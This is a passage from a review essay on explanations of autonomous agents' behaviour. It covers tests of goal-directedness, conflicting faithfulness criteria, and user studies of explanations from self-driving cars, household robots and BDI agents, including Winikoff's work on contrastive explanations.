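| Remove the lane-change goal: give the car a route that stays in its lane | It does not brake | It still brakes |
| Remove the danger: take away the other vehicle | It still brakes | It does not brake |
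| Block the usual means: put a lorry so close behind that braking is dangerous | It finds another way to change lanes | It steers out of the way |
| Offer a better means of avoiding a collision: clear the lane to the right | It still brakes | It moves to the right |

A car with a fixed rule to brake whenever something appears in front of it would also stop braking if the other vehicle disappeared, so removing the danger isn't enough to show that the car has a goal. But a car with this rule would brake even with a lorry close behind, and it would ignore the free lane. A car that is trying to avoid a collision should try another way, as Romeo does when he meets a wall.

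These tests can mislead if a change affects more than researchers intended. Ward and colleagues describe how the language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under a simple reading of the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But it may instead have refused because the added words indicated what the text was about. Manalu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by discarding images in which the glare of a removed vehicle's tail lights was still visible.

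There is also a more basic doubt about whether tests can establish goals at all. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), goal-directedness is not an objective property, and measures of it only show how well a formal model fits a system. If so, there may be no single fact about which goal produced the braking. But the outcomes in the table would still be facts, and an explanation that gets them wrong would misdescribe the car. Some researchers look for more direct evidence inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to an agent's surroundings with a search of its internal activity for the location of its goal and its planned steps.

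### Agents with programmed goals

Much of this testing is unnecessary for a BDI agent, because its program contains the goal. If a BDI car brakes because its plan for avoiding collisions became active, a record of the program's run will show this. The explanation is faithful as long as the component that writes it reads that record correctly and leaves out nothing decisive, but we still don't know whether it helps a passenger.

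The desires in a policy graph played no part in controlling the car, although they look much like the goals in a BDI program. The BDI approach also can't simply be extended to agents that learned their behaviour. Ward and colleagues point out that BDI frameworks usually take intentions as given, which makes them unsuitable for finding out what a trained system intends.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

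Careful tests can still give conflicting results. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that score or select the inputs behind a model's output. They built a model with four inputs and an output of 20, and three explanations that rank the inputs differently. The table gives their results under three common criteria.

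| Two inputs ranked highest | Error in predicting the effect of changing a single input (lower is better) | Output lost when only these two inputs remain (lower is better) | Output lost when these two inputs are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the most faithful by one criterion. None of the figures is a mistake, because the criteria measure different things. Suppose a car would brake for either a pedestrian or a red light, and both are present. An explanation that cites only the pedestrian passes if researchers remove just the light, since the car still brakes. It fails if they remove just the pedestrian, because the car still brakes for the light.

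Something similar happened when Manalu and colleagues compared two real driving models, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, on the same driving events. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 cases. For Alpamayo-1.5, this happened in 71 of 155 cases. By this criterion, AutoVLA's reasons are much more faithful.

The researchers then changed the meaning of the reasons, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on, and measured how much more the path moved than when they only reworded the reasons. For AutoVLA, this extra movement was 1% to 10% of the effect of blanking the cameras, compared with 14% to 19% for Alpamayo-1.5. So Alpamayo-1.5's reasons influence its path more, although AutoVLA's reasons describe its path better.

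Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a requirement to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model, and that this choice has to suit the explanation's use. Their argument covers explanations that score or select inputs, but explanations that cite intentions raise the same question. "It braked to avoid a collision" could mean that the car would not have braked without the danger, or that the danger was enough to make it brake whatever else was going on. An accident investigator may need to know whether the first is true, while a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next time may care more about the second.

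A researcher who reports that an explanation is "faithful" should therefore also say what claim they tested, what they changed, and how they combined the results. Otherwise, a designer could try several criteria and report only the one that the explanation passes.

### Faithful, useful, both or neither

Since faithfulness and usefulness can come apart, there are four possible combinations. The table gives an invented driving example of each.

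| | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "It braked to avoid a vehicle that was cutting in." The passenger was looking at her phone, and now knows that the car will probably drive on once the way is clear. | "It braked to avoid a vehicle that was cutting in." The passenger saw this happen and had already worked out why the car braked. |
| **Unfaithful** | "It stops to obey red lights." The car actually stops only when the vehicle ahead does. In heavy traffic, a passenger who did not know what to expect can now predict most of its stops. | "It braked to change lanes to the left." The car actually braked to avoid a collision, so the passenger learns nothing about when it will brake again. |

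Ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because readers may approve of a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. For example, people who watch a car stop behind another vehicle at a red light can't see whether it stopped for the light or for the vehicle.

A faithfulness score can't show whether an explanation is useful, either. The two examples in the faithful row differ only in what the passenger already knew. They use the same sentence about the same car, so any score calculated from the sentence and the car must be the same for both.

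### Do prediction tests measure both?

A prediction test might seem to measure both faithfulness and usefulness, because participants' answers count as correct only if they match what the car does. An unfaithful explanation should therefore lead to wrong answers.

This works if the test includes situations in which the stated goal and the real one lead to different behaviour. Take the car that stops only when the vehicle ahead does, and suppose participants have to predict what it will do at 20 red lights. At 18 of them, a vehicle ahead is stopping. At the other two, the road ahead is empty and the car drives through. Participants who rely on the red-light explanation will get 18 right, or 90%. If the road is empty at 10 of the lights instead, they will get only 50%. The first test therefore makes a false and dangerous explanation look nearly as good as a true one. A test that used only CoinRun's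 training levels would be worse still, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

Even a well-chosen set of situations tests only whether an explanation fits the agent's behaviour. Someone who predicted AutoVLA's direction from its stated reasons would usually have been right, but changing those reasons had little effect on the path. The reasons and the path may both depend on the same camera images. This may not matter to a passenger who only wants to know which way the car will go, but an engineer who tried to correct the path by correcting the reasons would have little success.

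Low scores are also ambiguous, since the explanation may be false or participants may have misunderstood it, as many people did with the logical conditions in the capture-the-flag study by Siu, Leahy and Mann. To tell these apart, researchers have to test the agent without participants. If the agent behaves as the explanation implies and people still predict wrongly, clearer wording may help. If the agent behaves differently, the explanation has to change.

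## Cars and household robots: which explanations people prefer

Researchers studying explanations for cars and household robots have mostly asked people to write or rate them. Neither task tests whether people can predict what the car or robot would do next. The results show in some detail which explanations people prefer, and one group has designed a robot's explanations around those preferences.

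### Two surveys about driving

*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* describes two online surveys in the United States. In the first, 54 participants each watched seven of 14 short animations of a blue car, seen from above. In one scene, the car brakes when a ball rolls into the road. Gyevnar and colleagues told participants where the car was going and asked for four different accounts of what it did.

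In the second survey, 382 other people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the explanations written for it. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how detailed, satisfying and complete it was, and the researchers averaged these scores into one quality score. The table gives the four requests and the ratings of a good and a poor answer for a scene in which the car turns right and stops for two pedestrians.

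| Request | What participants had to write | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | To obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.80) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced the car | Two pedestrians were waiting, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The zebra crossing influenced it a bit (2.00) |
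| Counterfactual | What changes to the scene would make the car act differently | Without the pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and maybe hit them (2.13) |
| Descriptive | What the car did | Not rated | Not rated |

Answers to the teleological request scored slightly higher on average than answers to the counterfactual one (estimated effect 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). But the effect for the mechanistic request was 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14), so asking writers for a purpose produced no better explanations than asking them what had influenced the car. The counterfactual request may also have put writers at a disadvantage, because it asked them to change the scene rather than explain what had happened in it.

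The main evidence for favoring explanations that give purposes comes from raters, who judged how far each explanation dealt with the car's goals, other traffic, and the road layout or traffic laws. When the researchers considered all these features together, perceived purpose was the best predictor of both quality and trust, whichever request the writer had answered. On its own, perceived purpose predicted satisfaction no better than layout and laws did. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect match.

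These correlations don't show that adding a purpose to an explanation improves it. Careful writers may mention purposes and also write better in other ways, and a rater who likes an explanation may score it generously on every scale. Also, 73% of the 986 explanations that people rated combined at least two kinds of content, for example by saying that the car saw a crossing and stopped to let people cross.

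People mention purposes without being asked. Gyevnar and colleagues found phrases such as "in order to" and "to let" in 38% of the descriptive accounts. The true figure may be lower, because the most common phrase they counted was "wait to", which can simply describe what a car is doing.

Telling writers that the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to how raters judged their explanations. The researchers described the blue car as self-driving to half of the writers and simply as a car to the other half. Raters found as much purpose in one group's explanations as in the other's and rated both equally highly. This is good evidence that people write about a machine's goals as readily as a person's. It is weaker evidence about how people receive such explanations, because the second survey always called the car self-driving, so no rater judged an explanation of a human driver's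 actions.

### When people want an explanation from a kitchen robot

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked when people want an explanation and what they want it to contain. In one of their examples, a user asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it because it can't open the door while holding cups. The user may not have thought of this.

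Thirty-three volunteers from universities looked at a picture of a kitchen and read three to six scenes in which the robot did something unexpected. For each scene, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they would want an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation at one level of surprise would have a 77% chance at the next. The analysis treats the 120 answers as independent, although some people gave several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

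A larger study had a similar result. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something. They then rated possible responses, such as an apology, a request for help or an explanation of why the robot acted as it did. The explanation was always one of the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot had behaved normally and succeeded.

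The six explanations in the kitchen survey differed widely in how useful participants thought they were.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of the robot's intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
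| The action itself | 1.53 |

The high-level goal alone, the barest form of intention-based explanation, did hardly better than a statement of the action. In the dishwasher scene, this is because the user gave the order and already knows that the robot is dealing with the cups, but may not know that the dishwasher is closed. This fits the suggestion by Malle and colleagues that observers can infer a person's desires more easily than their beliefs.

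Wang and colleagues conclude that people want a concise explanation that states the intention behind a surprising action and the relevant context. The extensive accounts scored lower, which supports the preference for concise explanations. The evidence that people want to hear the intention is weaker, because no two of the six explanations differed only in whether they stated it.

### Two algorithms built from the answers

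Wang and colleagues turned these preferences into two algorithms for BDI robots. One determines when the robot explains an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user would expect to follow it. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists therefore explains each new pair of actions only once. Each user can have separate lists, so the robot could tell someone who didn't hear the order why it is heading for the kitchen.

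The other algorithm decides what to put in the explanation. A BDI robot's plans are nested. For example, opening the dishwasher is part of storing a used cup. Each plan has conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it. The algorithm collects these conditions from the plans above the current one, then reads forwards from the surprising action until it reaches an action that will change one of them. In the example, the relevant condition is that the dishwasher is closed. Going to the dishwasher doesn't change this, but opening the door does, so the algorithm stops there. The explanation would be something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

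The ratings thus shaped both the timing and the content of the explanations. But the explanations are only loosely tied to surprise, because the lists record pairs of actions and ignore the situation. For example, if the robot has already explained why it went to the dishwasher before the table, it won't explain this again, even if the door is already open the second time and the user has more reason to be puzzled.

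Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason, a platform for programming BDI agents, and ran it on simulated tasks like those in the survey. The prototype produced explanations of the kind that participants had favoured, which shows that a robot can generate them from its own program. The researchers didn't show these explanations to any new participants, so they didn't test whether the lists would pick out what surprises a new user, or whether that user would then get on better with the robot. They plan experiments with real robots and a wider range of people.

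### Beliefs, goals or both

The kitchen survey compared a goal alone with several richer explanations, but not with a belief alone or with a goal and a belief together. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) made those comparisons with 468 participants in the UK. It presented 28 actions of a household robot, such as preparing a meal, each with one explanation. A belief explanation for preparing the meal was that it was close to a usual mealtime. A goal explanation gave the action's aim, a hybrid explanation gave both the belief and the goal, and a baseline explanation only restated the action.

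Each participant rated seven explanations of each kind from 1 to 7 for how useful they were in understanding the action, so the total for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

| Explanation | Median total | Median total divided by seven |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Baseline | 20 | 2.9 |

64% of participants rated hybrid explanations highest or tied for highest. The difference between belief and goal explanations was not statistically significant. When Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each participant's baseline total from the other three, belief explanations did score significantly higher than goal explanations. But subtracting the same number from both totals can't change which a participant rated higher, so the new result comes from running the test on three kinds of explanation instead of four.

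Goals did far better here than in the kitchen survey. One likely reason is that participants in the kitchen survey already knew the task, whereas people have to guess the goal of a robot that prepares a meal without an order. The goals may also have been more specific here. Kopecka and colleagues took them from a diagram that breaks the robot's overall aim, meeting the user's needs, into smaller goals and actions. "To meet your needs" would explain everything the robot did, so it would probably have scored as badly as the high-level goals in the kitchen.

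The hybrid explanations also had the advantage of containing more information. Raters in the driving survey gave higher scores to longer explanations. To separate the effect of length from the effect of combining a goal and a belief, researchers would have to compare a hybrid explanation with one that gives two beliefs or two goals.

Usefulness ratings can also reflect how people feel about the robot. Participants with a more positive attitude towards it rated all four kinds of explanation as more useful, including the baseline, which told them nothing new. The estimated effect was larger for the baseline (1.56) than for the hybrid explanations (0.78). Participants answered the attitude questions after seeing the explanations, so their attitudes could have affected their ratings, or the explanations could have affected their attitudes. Either way, when people say that an explanation helped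 them understand an action, they may partly mean that they like the robot.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 participants a picture of one of three household robots, ranging from a machine with a gripper to a lifelike humanoid, and asked them to write the explanations they would expect from it. Between 64% and 74% of the explanations implied some mental capacity, with the lowest share for the least human-looking robot. These figures cover perceiving and thinking as well as wanting, so they don't show support for purposes in particular. The researchers counted "The fridge was empty," for example, as perceiving.

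Only two of the 1,800 answers explicitly mentioned an alternative the robot could have chosen. People might still prefer a contrastive explanation if offered one, a possibility that *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tests directly. Kopecka and Such caution that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would prefer or find most useful.

### Tuning explanations to the majority

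If 64% of people rank hybrid explanations first, a designer who gives everyone hybrid explanations may serve the other 36% badly.

| | Majority (80 people) | Minority (20 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid explanation | 6 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Goal explanation | 4 | 6 | 4.4 |

The hybrid explanation has the higher average rating, so the designer adopts it. The minority now receive an explanation they rate at 2, even though they would rate an available alternative at 6. If everyone received the kind they preferred, the average rating would be 6.

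However, the ratings don't show whether the minority would understand the robot better with the goal explanations they prefer, because the same ratings could occur in either of two opposite cases. Suppose these people correctly predict the robot's next action 4 times out of 10 after a hybrid explanation and 8 times after a goal explanation, perhaps because the extra detail confuses them. Giving them hybrid explanations would then reduce their understanding as well as their satisfaction. But they might instead get 8 right after the hybrid explanation and 4 after the goal explanation, because they need the detail they dislike. Giving them the explanation they prefer would then halve their score.

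The evidence is mixed on whether designers can tell in advance who belongs to the minority. In an earlier paper by Kopecka, Such and Luck, *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, people who tend to look at a situation as a whole preferred goal explanations, while more analytic thinkers preferred belief explanations. In the study of 468 people, the clearest link was that those who attribute behaviour to the interplay of a person and their surroundings found hybrid explanations more useful. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* reports no significant correlation between participants' characteristics and the responses they wanted.

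### When people prefer what helps them least

An experiment with a simulated self-driving car shows that the explanations people prefer aren't always the ones that help them perform best, though it compared formats of explanation rather than purposes. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), 17 participants directed the car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a heat map of the scene. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that an irrelevant detail in the explanation, such as the time of day, signalled a bad suggestion.

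On average, participants ranked sentences first, heat maps second and decision trees last. But 20% ranked decision trees above heat maps, and more than a quarter performed at least as well with another format as with sentences. Several participants did worst with the format they liked best. There were only 17 participants, so each of these groups is just a few people and the percentages are rough.

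Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, repeated the comparison with 30 participants. People again preferred sentences and liked decision trees least, yet they made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees. The researchers then tested ways of personalising the format with 60 participants. One program chose formats only by the feedback each person gave. Another balanced this feedback against the person's record of mistakes, by choosing formats with the probabilities

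d_B = λ × d_P + (1 − λ) × d_T

Here d_P favours the formats the person likes, d_T favours those with which the person makes few mistakes, and λ is the weight on preference. The program predicts which way the person will turn. If the predicted turn is correct, λ is the program's confidence in that prediction. If it is a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus that confidence.

Suppose a heat map has a probability of 0.7 based on someone's preferences but only 0.1 based on their record of mistakes. If the program predicts with 80% confidence that they will turn correctly, it shows a heat map with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it predicts with 80% confidence that they will turn wrongly, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

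Participants gave more positive feedback with the program that followed only their preferences than with the balanced program, but they also accepted more wrong suggestions and took longer routes. This is the most direct evidence here that tuning explanations to what people like can leave them worse off. The evidence is limited because doing well in this task largely meant spotting an irrelevant detail, and each participant tried only two of the five strategies. The balanced program also did not do detectably better than giving everyone sentences.

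*Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback* (Boggess, Chen and Feng, 2020), an earlier study, measured preference but not performance. Its 88 participants chose how a program explained a robot's route, including how much detail it gave and which words it used. They were more satisfied with these personalised explanations than with basic ones, but did not feel that they understood them any better. The personalised explanations also gave a reason, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", while the basic ones only stated the move. Participants may therefore have been more satisfied because of the reason, not the personalisation.

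The same study shows how much a stated preference depends on the question. Participants chose the personalised explanation in 57% of the comparisons on individual maps, but at the end 92% said they preferred personalised explanations overall.

### Could these surveys have shown that purposes help?

The surveys on cars and household robots show that people use purposes to explain what a machine does, and that they like explanations in which they see a purpose, especially with the relevant context. The surveys could not have shown that purposes help, because participants never had to use an explanation to predict or decide anything. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the explanations people found more satisfying would also help them predict what a self-driving car will do.

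This would have been hard to find out with the driving animations. The researchers had scripted the blue car's movements, so there was no driving system behind it and no fact about what it would have done at the next junction. Raters had also watched the whole scene before they read any explanation. Those who had said an explanation would help them understand the scene were hardly more satisfied with the explanations they then read (the correlation was 0.07). The correlation would probably be stronger if high ratings came from filling gaps in people's understanding.

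The household robots offered a better opportunity to score participants' answers, even though people only read about them. The kitchen robot's program and the diagram of goals behind the 28 actions both specify what the robot does under which conditions, so they could have supplied the right answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked participants to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and scored their answers against the known goals. In the dishwasher scene, it would have been enough to also ask where the robot would go first if the dishwasher were already open.

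The explanations people rate highest might not do best on such a question. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments with much simpler systems, in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions more than mechanistic ones did. For the kitchen robot, a counterfactual explanation might be "If the dishwasher had been open, I would have gone to the table first." This gives the answer outright, although raters in the driving survey liked counterfactual explanations least.

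## Coffee, pancake and rescue robots: preference compared with trust

Someone who asks why the kitchen robot went to the dishwasher may want to know why it went there instead of to the table. Researchers call the alternative the asker had in mind the foil, and an answer to "why X instead of F?" a contrastive explanation. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it gives reasons for what the robot actually did.

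Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* presents a method for producing contrastive explanations and a study of how people respond to them. Winikoff measured both preference and trust, and gave some participants no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people preferred the kind of explanation that was associated with lower trust.

### From a goal-plan tree to an explanation

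A goal-plan tree is a diagram of the ways a BDI agent can reach a goal. The goal is at the top, its subgoals branch out below it, and the actions are at the ends of the branches. For some goals the agent has to carry out every branch, and for others it chooses one. It can choose some options only if a certain condition holds.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three options.

| Option | Condition | Steps |
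|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (free but bad) | A staff card is available | Get a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get coffee |
| Ann's office (free and decent) | Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee |
| Shop (good but expensive) | The agent has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee |

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and it could use either its own card or a colleague's. It gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. To explain why it got its own card, the algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting desires, beliefs and valuings.

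The desires are the goals above the action. The algorithm leaves out any goal the agent meets by choosing one option, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee". The beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and those, such as Ann's absence, that ruled out other options. The valuings come from options the agent could have taken but didn't. If it had money for the shop and still went to the kitchen, it must have preferred the kitchen.

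The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six factors, and a contrastive question filters them. The table shows which factors remain when the foil is a colleague's card, which is Winikoff's example, and applies the same rules to a trip to the shop.

| Factor | Kind | Full answer | "Instead of a colleague's card?" | "Instead of going to the shop?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Yes | No | Yes |
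| It had its own card | Belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Yes | No | Yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Yes | No | Yes |

A colleague's card would also have led to kitchen coffee, so the desire for kitchen coffee can't explain why the agent used its own card. The algorithm drops this desire, along with everything else from above the point where the two actions diverge. The trip to the shop diverges from the agent's action at the top of the tree, so in that comparison the algorithm drops nothing.

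A contrastive explanation therefore mentions a goal only if the foil would not also have served that goal. In many cases it won't be intention-based, even though the agent has explicitly programmed goals.

People often don't say which foil they have in mind. When they don't, the method keeps every factor that belongs in the answer for at least one possible foil. In the coffee example, this again gives all six factors, so the explanation gets shorter only once the asker names the colleague's card.

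Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much the filter shortens explanations. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length, however long the full one became. Like the scores for policy graphs, this result was calculated from the explanations alone, without testing them on readers.

### Reasons for choosing one option over another

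Two earlier surveys asked which kinds of factor people prefer in explanations. In the first, Winikoff and colleagues gave 109 people the coffee scenario and five explanations to rank. The two that did best both included a valuing. One combined it with the relevant beliefs, and the other compared the options in detail (for example, the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's). An explanation that gave the goal and the belief that made the action possible ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room") did worse.

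*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a fictional phone assistant called SAM. SAM buys a bus ticket for a user who normally walks or cycles home, and the surprised user presses a button for an explanation. The explanations could also contain a link, a statement that one action makes a later one possible. The table shows how 74 people ranked the explanations.

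| What the explanation contained | Rank |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and a valuing | First |
| Beliefs, a valuing, a desire and a link | Joint second |
| A valuing | Joint second |
| Beliefs | Joint last |
| Beliefs and a desire | Joint last |

Winikoff and Sidorenko used these rankings to estimate how each kind of factor changed the odds that someone would prefer an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, beliefs by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link reduced them by 69%.

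The evidence that people want to hear the desire is weak. The two lowest-ranked explanations differed only in whether they included it, and their rankings were not detectably different. People also had little to learn from hearing it, because the desire was to let the user catch the bus, which is easy to guess when SAM has just bought a bus ticket.

A link also gives a purpose, since SAM bought the ticket so that the user could take the bus. But only the longest explanation contained a link, and Winikoff and Sidorenko caution that people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

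Valuings explain why an agent chose one option over another, so both surveys suggest that people like this kind of explanation. People also ask for it when they pose a contrastive question.

### Three groups and six scenarios

For the 2026 study, Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did. One group then read a full explanation, another read a contrastive explanation, and the third read no explanation.

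After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. After the third scenario for each system, they completed a longer trust questionnaire. The two groups that received explanations also rated the explanations' quality and level of detail, and how well they themselves understood the decision. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose between them.

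Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check, which asked whether they agreed with an absurd statement, such as that autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their answers about trust were inconsistent. This left 104 people, about 35 in each group.

| | What the system did | Reasons in the contrastive explanation | What the full explanation added | Preferred |
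|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | It had not collected them yet; it wanted to collect everything and make pancakes | Contrastive |
| 2 | The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make the mix and the pancakes | Contrastive |
| 3 | The robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready; it wanted to cook and make pancakes | Full |
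| 4 | The drone flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Its battery was low; it had no new requests; its goal was to support the rescue | Full |
| 5 | The drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer, holding supplies that it had not yet delivered | Its battery was not low; it had no new requests; its task and goal | No significant difference |
| 6 | The drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | It had not delivered the supplies; its battery was not low; it had no new requests; its task and goal | No significant difference |

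The preferences in the first four scenarios were clear, with p-values below 0.004. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no effect.) In scenario 6, the median answer was that the two explanations were equally good, but people were split between those who preferred one and those who preferred the other.

These preferences appeared only when people compared the two explanations directly. When each group rated the kind it had received, the two groups gave similar quality scores in every scenario and did not differ in how often they thought the level of detail was about right. Users who prefer the contrastive explanation when shown both may therefore be just as satisfied with the full one if it is the only one they see. However, fewer people contributed to the comparison between groups, so the study could have missed a small difference in ratings.

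### The pancake and the wrong foil

In scenario 3, the first side of the pancake is ready and the robot flips it with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula," and the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Both actions would have turned the pancake over, so the algorithm removed the fact that the first side was ready from the explanation.

But a participant may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment instead of letting it cook longer, and the algorithm had removed the fact that answers this question. Participants also couldn't tell which question the explanation was meant to answer, because it didn't mention throwing. Winikoff suggests that this mismatch may be why people preferred the full explanation here.

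Scenario 4 has a similar problem, although its explanation includes the foil. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it had not reached the station yet. A participant is more likely to have wondered why it wasn't guiding the rescuer. The reason is the low battery, which only the full explanation includes.

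People may therefore have preferred full explanations in these two scenarios because of the choice of foil rather than a general dislike of contrastive explanations. An unstated foil isn't always a problem. In scenario 2, people preferred "because I do not have a mixer", where the foil (using a mixer) is easy to infer.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* recommends that designers make sure the foil matches what the user expected, for example by asking the user to state it. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari describe a method that requires the user to state the foil. If a user asks why a household robot ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge, the method finds the condition that ruled out the fridge and the moment in the robot's log when the robot stopped believing there was beer inside. They acknowledge that users may not know which foil to name. Someone can be puzzled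 by a drone's flight path without having a particular alternative in mind.

### Trust with and without an explanation

The table gives the median scores from the longer trust questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.5 |

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who received full ones. (A second passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest for both systems either way.) Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. According to the paper's discussion, full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not significant.

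There was a significant difference in whether people believed the system had done what it should. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read a full explanation were less confident of this than people who read none. These were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation. A designer who followed those preferences would have chosen an explanation that left people with more doubts about the system than no explanation did.

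Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complex may lower trust and confidence, but the results don't fit this well. The full explanations in scenarios 3 and 4 each gave four reasons, whereas those in scenarios 5 and 6 gave six or seven and did not significantly lower confidence.

Another possible reason is that the explanations repeated what participants already knew. Winikoff cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to follow a system's recommendations when they received explanations, and speculated that this might be because the information was familiar. The full explanation in scenario 4 may also have given people a reason to object. It includes the fact that the drone had no new requests, which could remind readers that the drone had already accepted a request to guide a rescuer and wasn't doing so.

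Trust also depended on what people thought of technology before they read about either system. The correlation between general trust in technology and trust in the system was 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. Winikoff and Sidorenko found a similar correlation, 0.46, for SAM. Random assignment should spread these attitudes fairly evenly across the groups, but with only about 35 people in each, some imbalance can remain.

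### How strong is the evidence on trust?

Winikoff concludes that contrastive explanations are more effective than full ones because people who received them had more trust, a better sense of understanding and more confidence that the system was right. The evidence on understanding is very weak. The two groups differed in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.04). Even if the type of explanation made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The study also measured only how well people felt they understood the decision.

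For trust, the p-values were 0.009 for the pancake robot and 0.042 for the drone. Because they ran many tests, Winikoff and Sidorenko had counted results as significant only if the p-value was below 0.005. By that standard, none of the differences between groups in the 2026 study would be significant, but all four preferences would be.

That may be too strict. The study compared the contrastive and full groups 26 times across all its measures. Five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, all favoring contrastive explanations. If there were no real differences, one or two such results would be typical. But the same people answered all the questions, so if the contrastive group happened to contain more trusting people, that could have produced several of the five results. The advantage may be real, but this study alone doesn't establish it.

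Excluding 27 people for inconsistent answers adds to the uncertainty. Winikoff put each person's answers to the short and long trust questions on the same ten-point scale and excluded anyone whose answers differed by two points or more. This probably removed some careless participants. But trust was also one of the outcomes, and someone can reasonably approve of a particular action while remaining wary of the system as a whole.

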